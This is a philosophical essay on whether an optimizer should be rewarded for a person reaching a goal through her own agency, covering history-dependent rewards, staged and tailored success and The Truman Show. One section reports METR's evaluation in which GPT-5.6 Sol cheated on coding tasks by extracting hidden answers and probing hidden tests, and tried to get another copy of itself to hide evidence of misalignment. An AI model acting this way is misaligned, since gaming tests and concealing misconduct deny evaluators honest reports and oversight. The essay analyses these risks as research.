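# Making self-authored success an optimizer's goal: the proposal and the problem of staged achievement

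## Rewarding how a result came about

A self-authored success is a result that a person reaches through her own agency, such as learning a language, finding a proof or climbing a mountain. Such results seem to lose some or all of their value when someone else supplies them. For example, a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit gets the view without having climbed the mountain.

This is a problem for an optimizer, an agent that predicts the results of its options and picks the one that scores highest on its objective, the rule for scoring what happens. If the objective covers only the result, the optimizer has an incentive to produce that result by the surest means available, which will often leave the person with nothing to do. One proposed repair is to change the objective from "X happens" to "the person reached X through her own agency". This would at least remove the incentive to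 hand people finished results. The standard worry is that the optimizer would then rig circumstances until the person "succeeds".

Suppose Mara wants to climb a hard mountain. A powerful optimizer can predict the weather, the rock and Mara herself far better than she can, and its objective is for her to have climbed the mountain. Mara and the optimizer appear to have the same goal.

### Final states and histories

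Write s for the final state of the world and X for the claim "Mara is on the summit". The simplest objective looks only at s:

U(s) = 1 if X holds in s, and 0 otherwise.

A history, written h, is the whole course of events that leads to a result. An objective over histories can add a clause:

U(h) = 1 if X holds at the end of h and A(h) holds, and 0 otherwise.

A(h), the authorship condition, requires Mara to have reached the summit through her own agency. Because the scores are only 0 and 1, an option's expected score is its probability of scoring 1. Under U(s), the optimizer picks the option most likely to put Mara on the summit, and flying her there by helicopter will usually be more likely to succeed than having her climb. Under U(h), it picks the option most likely to end with her on the summit having got there herself. The helicopter scores 0 because it fails the authorship condition.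 If the two endings match in every detail, no function of s can give them different scores.

Computer scientists who study automated planning met this distinction in more ordinary settings. Their usual model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward R(s) that depends on the current state alone. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the current state is often the wrong thing to reward. In their example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within a set number of steps, even though the delivered cup looks the same whether or not anyone asked.

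They wrote such rewards in a logic whose formulas describe the past. One of its connectives is "since". The formula "W since B" is true now if B was true at some moment and W has been true at every moment after it. As a first attempt at Mara's authorship condition, A(h) could be "W since B", where B is "Mara is at base camp" and W is "Mara is moving or resting under her own power". The optimizer then scores 1 when X and "W since B" are both true. If Mara takes a helicopter from base camp, W is false during the ride, so the optimizer does not score 1.

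*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a general definition of a history-dependent reward function. It maps each finite sequence of states to a number, whereas an ordinary reward function maps each single state to a number, so the same state can earn different rewards depending on what came before it. The paper also describes a standard way to convert a problem with history-dependent rewards into an easier one with ordinary rewards, by enlarging the state to include whatever part of the past the reward needs. For example, rewarding a goal only the first time it comes true takes one extra bit, which records whether the goal has been true before. The enlarged problem keeps the same actions and probabilities, and a policy that is optimal for it is optimal for the original.

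In Mara's case the extra bit would record whether anything has carried her since base camp. "On the summit, carried" and "on the summit, not carried" are then different states, and an objective over enlarged states can prefer one to the other. The distinction between states and histories therefore depends on how much of the past the description of a state includes. The extra bit is correct by definition in the mathematics, but a summit register, a GPS track or Mara's own memory is a physical record, and an optimizer that scores the record can get its score by altering it.

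The planning papers also contain a small version of the problem about agency. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a care robot that is rewarded for making sure a patient takes his pill exactly once every eight hours, and penalized if it fails to stop him from taking more. The robot is rewarded for another person's act, and the reward is the same whether it reminds him, persuades him or hides the pill in his food. This may be tolerable with medicine, because the purpose of the pill is the patient's health, but how the result comes about matters much more when someone wants to climb a mountain, because the purpose is the climber's own achievement.

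Judging authorship also requires a history that records more than states. Whether Mara climbs a rope or a winch pulls her up it at the same speed, her position at every moment is the same, but she lifts herself only in the first case. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) takes a step towards this by letting rewards depend on the history of both states and actions. It focuses on rewards that are "regular" functions of that history, which roughly means that a program with a fixed amount of memory could compute them in one pass through it.

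But the actions in these models are those of the agent that earns the reward. If the optimizer is that agent, Mara's steps are not on the list of actions. They are part of the transition probabilities, along with the wind and the loose rock, and the optimizer predicts them when it works out the effects of its own choices. A(h) therefore has to identify which of the events that the model treats as environment are Mara's doing, and the formalism does not by itself provide a way to do this.

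### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the distinction its usual names in 1997. A culmination outcome, which U(s) scores, is the final result regardless of how it came about. A comprehensive outcome, which U(h) scores, also includes the process, particularly the process of choice.

Sen compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that the two may have the same nutritional state, but fasting is a choice not to eat, and an assessment of how they are doing should reflect that. Since neither of them eats, they differ mainly in that one of them could have had a meal. A comprehensive outcome therefore has to include the options a person turned down as well as the events that took place.

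So even a complete film of Mara's climb might not show whether she could have turned back at the col and chose to go on, or had to go on because the optimizer had quietly closed every way down. If she never looked back, her steps would be the same in both cases, and the condition "W since B" would hold in both. A condition meant to capture choice as well as effort would therefore have to refer to the alternatives she had.

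Sen responded to cases like this by objecting to a narrow idea of what an outcome includes, not to assessing outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his alternative "comprehensive consequentialism", on which both consequences and the principles governing how they come about carry moral weight. The proposal about optimizers likewise keeps the idea of an agent that brings about the best outcome, but includes more in the outcome. Unlike someone comparing the fasting person with the starving one, who judges a situation that already exists, an optimizer with U(h) as its objective acts on the situation to raise the score.

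### Nozick's machines

The best-known argument for caring about A(h) comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that stimulates the brain so that its user seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while her body floats in a tank. She picks her experiences in advance and, once inside, believes they are real. Nozick expects most readers to refuse a lifetime of this, and he gives reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality that other people did not make.

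Most retellings stop at the experience machine, but Nozick goes on to suppose a "transformation machine" that could turn its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, which would satisfy the wish to be brave or kind. He does not think anyone would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something else must matter too. Perhaps people want to make a difference in the world. For that he imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced.

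The result machine gives people the results they "would have produced" themselves. If Mara would have climbed the mountain, it puts her on the summit, and if she would have failed, presumably it does not. She is able to make the climb and she really is on the summit, but she has not climbed the mountain. If something is still wrong with this, then having both the ability and the result is not the same as having done the thing, and an authorship condition that required only that Mara could have succeeded would be too weak.

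Nozick still thinks that something is wrong with the machines. He is most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us", and he suggests that people may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". He says that this idea connects with issues about free will and with causal accounts of knowledge, but he does not work out the connection. He also asks, in brackets, why people want to do things rather than only experience them, and does not answer the question.

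How much this establishes is open to dispute. The argument relies on readers finding that they would refuse to plug in, and a reader who would happily plug in has not contradicted herself. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) calls the passage a bit of a mystery and suggests that it may work as a kind of Rorschach test, since different readers come away with different arguments. Nozick gives the result machine a single sentence and no separate argument. He offers a strong intuition that doing matters, but no account of what doing is. The authorship condition is an attempt to provide one definite enough for an optimizer to act on.

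Fifteen years later, Nozick added a case that involves no machine. He asks whether we would want our children to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected. They are proud of their art, but the critics and their friends only pretend to admire it. Their partners seem faithful but are not. He thinks few people would call that a wonderful life. He also says that we want our choosing, among other things, to be real and not merely apparent. The deceived artist is closer to Mara's situation than the person in the tank is, because the artist really does paint, and other people fake only the success.

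### Five ways of interfering

An optimizer has several ways to make Mara's climb succeed, and they do not all raise the same problem.

- Delivery: the optimizer produces the result itself and hands it over, as when it flies Mara to the summit.
- Backstop: the optimizer sets up hidden help that would produce the result if Mara's own effort failed, such as a drone behind the ridge that would haul her up the last pitch if she stopped.
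- Staging: the optimizer arranges a false appearance of success, or a false setting for it, as when it swaps her map and the summit sign so that she climbs an easy peak and takes it for the hard one.
- Tailoring: the optimizer chooses real circumstances because it predicts that Mara will succeed in them, and so steers her to the one week, route and partner with which it expects her to get up.
- Shaping: the optimizer changes Mara's desires, beliefs or character so that she tries and succeeds, for instance through years of well-chosen books and remarks that leave her stubborn and unafraid of heights.

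"Rigging" is the general word for backstops, staging, tailoring and shaping. It does not include delivery, because delivery takes the climbing away from Mara, while a rigged climb can leave every move to her. The boundaries are not exact. A backstop that is used becomes delivery for the part of the climb it covers. If the optimizer drills handholds into the real mountain and disguises them as natural rock, that is staging, because Mara is wrong about what she is climbing, even though the rock and the height are genuine. "Rigging" also sounds like an accusation, which may be unfair to some of what it covers. A mountain guide who waits for good weather is choosing circumstances in which the client is likely to succeed, which is a service clients pay for.

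Nozick's machines match some of these quite well. The experience machine is staging taken to its limit, and the result machine is delivery. The transformation machine resembles shaping, except that its users choose the change themselves. He has no machine for an unused backstop or for tailoring, and his formula does not obviously rule out either, because Mara still lives her own life in contact with reality when the drone sits idle behind the ridge or when the optimizer has picked the week.

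Moving from states to histories also doesn't determine which of these an optimizer would use, because any fixed behaviour maximizes some objective over histories. One such objective gives a score of 1 to histories in which the optimizer behaves that way at every step, and 0 to all others. An optimizer that never moves is maximizing some U(h), and so is one that drugs every climber in the valley. The behaviour of an optimizer that maximizes A(h) therefore depends on how the authorship condition is worded and on what a very capable planner can find that satisfies it.

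## The case for putting authorship into the objective

The most direct reason to put an authorship condition into the objective is that Mara wants to climb the mountain herself. If the optimizer's job is to give her what she wants, its objective should cover how she reaches the summit as well as whether she does.

### A preference about the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made this argument in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He describes optimization as the ability to squeeze the future into regions that rank high in one's preferences. A person who lives by her own strength does this imperfectly for herself. A helper is another agent that squeezes her future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't steer very precisely, so they leave her plenty to do, but a far more capable helper might not.

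Yudkowsky sees two dangers in such help. It may be so strong that the result no longer depends on the person's choices, or she may think it so reliable that she stops trying. The helper could try to avoid the second danger by pretending that no help will come, then helping anyway if things go badly. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence might succeed in this deception, but he answers that people may have preferences about external states of affairs as well as about their own psychological states. His example is "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do", which he compares to wanting a love affair with another sentient being and not with a convincing puppet. Deceiving Mara would change her beliefs but wouldn't satisfy this preference, because it is about whether she actually steers her life.

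"External states" means facts about the world, including facts about the past, so the argument covers histories. Someone who would happily plug into Nozick's experience machine will reject it. Everyone else will struggle to find a principled reason for an optimizer to respect Mara's preference about where she ends up but ignore her preference about how she gets there.

Yudkowsky also raises an objection to his own view. In his main example, an AI tops up a person's income, and one of two imaginary speakers minds the gift more if the AI chose the amount by predicting the final total. The other objects that no helper can serve a preference that depends on the exact algorithm it uses. The reply is that "My utility function is not up for grabs" when a goal is about the journey, though not all goals are. Someone trying to cure cancer, for example, doesn't care who cures it.

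A preference that is awkward to satisfy is still a preference. But this one affects the authorship condition, because if Mara minds how the optimizer arrives at its decisions, the history h has to include the optimizer's reasoning as well as the events on the mountain. Yudkowsky writes that once people can state such a preference firmly, building an agent that respects it is "a mere matter of Friendly AI", his term for AI that acts on human values, though building that agent is most of the difficulty.

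### Turning a rule into a ranking

Many concerns about process look more like rules than goals. "Don't carry Mara" is a rule, but an optimizer only maximizes a score. Moral philosophers have studied how to turn rules into goals, which they call "consequentializing". They start from a theory that judges acts by something other than their results, and look for a ranking of outcomes in which the acts the theory permits are exactly those with the top-ranked outcomes.

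Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to build the features of an act that a theory considers relevant into the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. This requires a broad idea of a consequence, close to Sen's comprehensive outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard for an act's outcome to cover everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself.

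The conversion takes some care. Suppose the rule forbids the optimizer from carrying Mara, and some overeager guides are about to haul her up two pitches (a pitch is a section of a climb, about a rope's length). The optimizer can prevent this only by lifting her one pitch itself.

| History | Times anyone carries Mara | Times the optimizer carries Mara |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer stays out and the guides haul her up two pitches | 2 | 0 |
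| The optimizer lifts her up one pitch and the guides stay away | 1 | 1 |

The rule requires the optimizer not to intervene. If outcomes are ranked by the total number of carries, with fewer being better, the optimizer should intervene, but if only its own carries count, the ranking agrees with the rule. The encyclopedia describes the same approach to promises. To explain why Abe shouldn't break his promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs, the ranking has to give special weight to Abe's own promises.

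The example also shows that the authorship condition differs from a rule of restraint. A(h) fails no matter who carries Mara, so an optimizer with U(h) as its objective has a reason to keep the guides away from her that an optimizer merely following the rule lacks.

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that philosophers can convert any plausible theory in this way. One general method is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. Brown disagrees. He takes consequentialism to require a single complete ranking of possible worlds, with an act being right exactly when its outcome comes top among those available, and proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

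- Agent neutrality: given the same alternatives, the theory gives every agent the same verdict.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one alternative is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

Dominance is the least obvious of these. Brown illustrates it with a theory on which an option is acceptable if it is at least 0.8 times as good as the best alternative. If the alternatives are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is acceptable but 80 is not. If they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so both 100 and 80 are acceptable. No single ranking fits both cases, because 100 must rank strictly above 80 in the first and level with it in the second. This matters for Mara because a "good enough" helper is a natural response to what Yudkowsky calls the desire "not to be optimized too hard".

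I think these limits are less serious for someone designing an optimizer than for a moral philosopher. Brown objects to rankings that vary with the agent or the set of alternatives because many different rankings would then fit the same theory, so none of them could be called "the good". A designer needs only one ranking that works. It can be specific to the optimizer, and it can depend on the alternatives if the history records which options the optimizer passed over. Dilemmas are an exception, because a maximizer will still pick an option when the rules forbid all of them.

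Uncertainty causes more trouble. Brown sets it aside for simplicity, but Mara's optimizer compares probabilities, so it needs numerical values as well as a ranking. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) mentions that one can recast an absolute ban on lying as each agent giving infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the optimizer gave infinite disvalue to carrying Mara, an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a carry would have the same expected score as an option certain to end in one. A finite penalty avoids this, and it would also let the optimizer carry her off a ledge if she had broken her leg. But the optimizer would then carry her whenever the expected gain was large enough, so somebody has to choose the size of the penalty.

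The general method also takes the theory's verdicts as its input. It can turn verdicts about authorship into scores, but someone first has to decide which of Mara's possible climbs count as hers. Some philosophers call the resulting theories gimmicky for this reason. They can still be used as a tool, as the philosopher Seth Lazar does when he converts his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it.

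### What a reward on states and actions cannot express

A more technical argument for scoring histories comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize its total reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy assigns an action to each state. The reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns a strictly higher total than every unacceptable one. In their stricter version, the acceptable policies must also earn equal totals. They proved that no such reward exists for some tasks in some environments, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

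Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Climbing has a natural version of this, because partners often take turns at leading, or going first on the rope. Suppose the optimizer controls a robot partner, the route has two pitches, and Mara wants the robot to lead exactly one of them. Write L1 and F1 for the robot's rewards for leading and following on pitch 1, and L2 and F2 for pitch 2. The designer then needs both of the acceptable totals,

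L1 + F2 and F1 + L2,

to be higher than both of the unacceptable ones,

L1 + L2 and F1 + F2.

But the two acceptable totals add up to L1 + L2 + F1 + F2, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies L2 and F2 by the same factor.

A reward on histories solves this by giving 1 at the top if the robot led exactly once. Adding a bit to the state to record who led pitch 1 would also solve it, so a designer who can add such a bit can get around the theorem.

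Such tasks are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, usually in environments with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly all cases no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a designer may need to know in advance which mountain Mara will choose.

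How much of this applies to authorship depends on what counts as authorship. A ban on carrying Mara needs no memory, since the designer can penalize each moment of carrying. A condition on the whole climb, such as Mara doing a fair share of the leading or making most of the decisions, is more like the robot's task. Most people's idea of having climbed a mountain seems to be a condition of this kind.

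### Writing the condition down

So there is probably some function over histories that scores Mara's climbs as she would, but that doesn't mean anyone can write it down. If a climb has a hundred moves and each is either Mara's own or not, there are already 2^100 (about 10^30) histories, too many to score one by one. Someone has to find a general rule, or train a model to imitate human judgements.

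*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Arbitrary functions from histories to numbers are among the most expressive, but they are "generally intractable to optimise", and the paper argues that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. It adds that many methods for learning a reward from human judgements assume that the reward depends only on the latest step. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and suggest that a reward of 7 has no meaning until somebody connects it to preferences over behaviour.

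In practice, then, the optimizer would maximize an approximation, which can go badly wrong. Take the earlier attempt, "Mara has moved or rested under her own power since she was at base camp", and suppose "base camp" means wherever her tent is. The optimizer can fly Mara and her tent to a spot ten metres below the summit and let her walk up. The condition holds, and the score is 1. If an honest climb has a 60% chance of success and the walk has a 99% chance, the optimizer will choose the walk. Nobody has tried this, so the wording might agree with Mara's judgement about every climb in history, but a planner searching for the highest score isn't limited to what people have tried.

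A defender of the proposal can reply that the same is true of every value. Abel and colleagues call reward "notoriously hard to specify", and they quote an example about the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork during housework. An optimizer with a slightly wrong definition of health or kindness could do terrible things too. If this is a reason to leave authorship out of the objective, it is also a reason to leave out health and kindness. And without authorship in its objective, an optimizer could again hand people results they did not achieve themselves, as in the helicopter example.

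This seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks authorship is uniquely vague, but it is less convincing as a claim that authorship is no harder than other values. If an optimizer works very hard at Mara's health and defines health well, she ends up healthy, and its effort doesn't make her any less healthy. When it works very hard at her having climbed the mountain by herself, its effort is one of the things that determine whether the authorship condition is met.

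## The objection from staged success

An optimizer with the objective "Mara climbed it herself" could leave the mountain as it is and rely on Mara. It could also change the rock, the safety arrangements or Mara herself until the sentence is almost certain to come true, and a powerful optimizer will usually find that this is more likely to score 1. If it has other uses for its time and resources, it will also prefer whichever of two reliable options uses less of them, and swapping a summit sign takes very little of either.

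The objection from staged success is that the authorship condition therefore defeats its own purpose, which was to leave the climb to Mara. If the optimizer's goal were only to get her to the summit, it could fly her there and ignore her character. The repaired objective requires that she climb there herself, so the optimizer has to secure her effort as well, which gives it a reason to control more of her life than before.

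### Three settings for one climb

Some invented figures show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the authorship condition asks only that Mara make a full effort, and call everything the optimizer arranges around the climb a setting. A setting's score is the probability that she makes a full effort and also reaches the summit:

P(full effort) × P(summit given full effort).

| Setting | P(full effort) | P(summit given full effort) | Score |
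|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Backstopped | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| Tailored and shaped | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the ordinary setting, the optimizer does nothing. Mara has a 60% chance of committing to the climb rather than staying home or turning back early, and half of her committed attempts reach the summit. The backstopped setting adds the hidden drone, but Mara doesn't know about it, so she is no more likely to try. In the tailored and shaped setting, the optimizer has chosen the circumstances and spent years shaping Mara, so she is almost certain both to try and to succeed. The optimizer chooses this setting, which is the most heavily engineered.

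Nearly half of the backstopped score (0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294) comes from climbs in which the drone does some of the work, and a stricter score could exclude them. But even a perfect backstop can't raise the score above 0.6, because it does nothing on days when Mara doesn't try. To get past 0.6, the optimizer has to shape Mara herself so that she is more likely to try. Shaping alone would bring the score only to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the optimizer also has a reason to change the circumstances.

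A defender of the proposal might suggest that the optimizer could wait while Mara keeps trying. Eleven independent attempts in the ordinary setting, each with a 0.30 chance of success, would give her a 1 − 0.7^11, or about 0.98, chance of succeeding at least once, which matches the engineered setting. But few people get eleven attempts at a hard mountain, and a failed attempt can kill. An optimizer that can wait can also rig every attempt, and two rigged attempts would raise her chance of success to about 0.9996.

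The simple objective favours rigging whenever the optimizer can raise one of the two probabilities without lowering the other enough to cancel the gain, so the exact figures don't matter much.

### *The Truman Show*

Peter Weir's film *The Truman Show* (1998) depicts a rigged life. Truman Burbank has lived since birth on Seahaven Island, which he takes for an ordinary seaside town. It is an enormous soundstage, and hidden cameras broadcast his life around the clock. Actors play his parents, wife, best friend and boss. Christof, the show's creator, controls even the weather. To stop Truman from leaving, Christof staged the death of Truman's father in a boating accident, which left Truman afraid of water. The actors also keep telling Truman how dangerous travel is.

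Truman's town, marriage, friendship and father's death are false. His fear of water is real, but Christof caused it, so it was shaped rather than staged. Some of Truman's choices go against the script. The producers intend him to fall in love with Meryl, but he falls for an extra called Sylvia, and after they fire her he keeps dreaming of Fiji, where he believes she has gone. His marriage is harder to classify, because he does marry Meryl, but the producers had picked her and removed the woman he preferred.

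Truman eventually slips out through a makeshift tunnel and sails away despite his fear. Christof raises a storm that nearly drowns him, but Truman keeps sailing until his boat hits the wall of the soundstage, where he finds a staircase and an exit. Christof then tells him the truth and urges him to stay, but Truman leaves.

Truman's escape matters because Christof, who arranged nearly everything else in Truman's life, does his best to prevent it. Truman also makes his final choice after learning where he is, so it doesn't rest on the false beliefs behind his earlier choices.

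Suppose Christof had wanted Truman to escape through his own courage. He would still have given Truman a fear of water, so that there was something to overcome. He would have left the basement unwatched and adjusted the storm so that it nearly drowned Truman. Every shot of the escape could have looked the same. Viewers of the actual film can tell that the escape is Truman's because the man with the most control over his surroundings is trying to stop it. Mara can never have this evidence, because the agent with the most control over her surroundings wants her to succeed, and even a storm on the ridge could be part of its plan.

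She is also less likely than Truman to find out, because a powerful optimizer would presumably make fewer mistakes than the crew that deceives him. Truman becomes suspicious because of the crew's mistakes: a stage light falls from the sky, rain falls on him alone, and a radio transmission describes his movements.

### The deceived businessman

If Mara never finds out, it is less obvious that a staged success harms her. Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, disputes the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying were true, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as he never felt the effects. Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, whereas defenders of the saying can say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. He suggests that most good and bad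 fortune belongs to a person identified by "his history and his possibilities", and not merely by his state at the moment.

A well-known case of this kind comes from Shelly Kagan's book *Normative Ethics* (1998). In Weijers's retelling (*Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, 2017), two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One was right. The other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the business, which was about to go bankrupt. Their experiences were the same, but most people are supposed to think that the man who was right had the better life. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, notes that the example combines deception about a spouse, about friends and about accomplishments. Only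 the deception about accomplishments resembles the case of Mara on the wrong peak.

Philosophers disagree about what the case establishes. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes a "Success Theory", which counts all of a person's preferences about her own life. On this theory, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if others deceive her, even if she never notices. According to Nandi Theunissen, Richard Kraut holds instead that only conscious experience directly affects how well a life goes, so it makes no difference whether a person's friends actually care for her. Kagan (1994) argues in *Me and My Life* that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with her life going well, and suggests that the two may call for different standards. Someone who accepts this distinction could say that a staged climb makes Mara's life go worse without making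 Mara worse off.

Weijers doubts that comparing the two businessmen can settle whether experience is all that matters. The undeceived man's life has everything the deceived man's has, plus the absence of deception, which Weijers calls a freebie. Anyone with the slightest doubt that only experience matters should take the freebie to be safe, so their choice is very weak evidence. He proposes a case with a real trade-off, in which Fred secretly becomes religious and hides it from his atheist wife Jenny, who loves their conversations against religion. His new faith makes him a more attentive husband, and Jenny dies happier than she would have been without the deception. It is much less clear here than in the businessmen's case that the undeceived life would have been better.

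Mara's situation is more like Jenny's than the businessman's. The people who deceive the businessman are selfish, while her optimizer, like Fred, is trying to help. Staging also gives her near-certainty of a convincing success in exchange for a 30% chance of a real one. A reader who prefers the undeceived businessman's life might still hesitate over this exchange.

But the objection to staging doesn't depend on staging being bad for Mara, because her preference for a real climb need not be about her own welfare. Hawkins would refuse to enter the experience machine because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, whether or not knowing is good for her. Even someone who agrees with Kraut about welfare can accept that Mara wants a real climb whether or not it is good for her.

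Weijers also objects that the businessman's story is implausible, since he would hardly miss so much deception and it would spoil the experiences themselves (hugs would be less tender, for example). This is a fair point about an unfaithful wife and a thieving partner, but it is less reassuring about an optimizer that can predict exactly what Mara will notice.

### What an inspector could find

Staging is nevertheless the easiest form of rigging to exclude, because requiring X to be true rules out most of it. If the optimizer swaps the signs so that Mara climbs an easy peak, X is false and the score is 0, however convinced she is. The designer has to define X by the mountain itself, not by Mara's beliefs or the summit register, and has to include the condition of the route to exclude disguised handholds. An inspector with enough time could settle these factual questions by examining the mountain.

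The inspector could also find a backstop, but only by looking beyond the climb, since a drone that stays behind the ridge has no effect on what Mara does. Shaping leaves traces in her past, but so does any upbringing, and the inspector would need a rule for telling the two apart.

In a tailored climb, the weather, the rock and the partner are what they appear to be, and Mara makes every move, so there is nothing false to find. Suppose an equally strong climber happens to choose the same kind of week and climbs the same route with an equally good partner. A complete record of events on the mountain could be the same for both climbs. The only difference is that the optimizer's reasoning explains why Mara was there that week.

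An authorship condition could refer to that reasoning, but it would then have to distinguish objectionable choices from unobjectionable ones, such as a forecaster's choice to tell Mara that Tuesday will be clear. A designer also cannot easily require the optimizer to have no influence on when she climbs. Suppose Mara asks it when to go, and it can foresee what she will do after each possible answer, including silence. Whatever it does, it knowingly determines which week she climbs. This influence would be harmless if a tailored success were still fully Mara's own, but that is a separate question.

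### A measured case of passing the test by other means

The argument so far has assumed that a capable system would look for unintended ways to satisfy a test of success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured a clear instance of this in June 2026, when it tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The result is a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

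METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software for running agents. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests.

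The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. But all three figures come from the same evaluation, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours results from a choice about which successes to count. The authorship condition is a similar choice about which of Mara's climbs to count.

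The evidence supports one step of the objection, that a trained system may pass a test of success in ways its designers would reject, often enough to change the overall result. It doesn't show that such a system would rig a person's achievements, because nobody's achievement was at stake. No one has shown that GPT-5.6 Sol is an optimizer in the strict sense, either. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a different test might have produced less cheating.

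The cheating also resembles staging much more than tailoring. The model made it look as if it had solved the task, and METR could recognize the trick once it had found it. Nothing in the evaluation corresponds to tailoring, in which an optimizer chooses real circumstances where someone else will succeed. If Mara's optimizer cheated in the same way as the model, requiring X to be real would deal with much of the problem.

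Detection is a weak point even so. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported such behaviour, but adds that it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection. An optimizer that loses points only for the rigging its designers discover has a similar incentive to rig in ways that they won't discover. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

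### Teachers and parents

One reply to the whole objection is that people arrange one another's successes all the time. A climbing instructor chooses a first route that a beginner can probably manage. A parent holds the saddle while a child learns to ride a bicycle. Teachers tailor exercises to be just within a pupil's ability, and they spend years trying to shape pupils into diligent people. People still accept that the child really learned to ride. If arranging circumstances always spoiled a success, hardly anyone would have achieved anything.

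This is enough to show that arranging circumstances doesn't by itself spoil a success. It defends the optimizer less well, because parents and teachers can't control nearly as much. *Free to Optimize* extends its point about imprecise human helpers to parents, who "can't predict the future or manipulate the kids in any fine-grained way". An instructor might raise a pupil's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50 and still not know on the morning of the climb whether she would complete it. Mara's optimizer raises her chance to 0.98, so it can be almost certain beforehand that she will succeed.

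People do begin to object when parents come closer to guaranteeing a result. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still has things she could do but little that she needs to do. He adds that not every child who gets too much help suffers for it.

Another difference is that a pupil usually knows her teacher chose the exercises, and she can ask why, complain or perhaps find another teacher. But authorship doesn't require this openness. A parent who shouts "I've got you" after letting go of the saddle is lying, but the child is riding entirely by herself. Her case differs from that of a secret backstop, which provides real help and hides it.

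The optimizer could be as open as any teacher, but the simple objective may give it a reason not to be. Suppose Mara would lose interest if she learned that the optimizer had made failure almost impossible, and her chance of making a full effort would drop from 0.99 to 0.7. Telling her would lower the score from 0.98 to about 0.69, so the optimizer would not tell her. A teacher might be tempted to do the same, but would find it much harder to keep such a secret for years.

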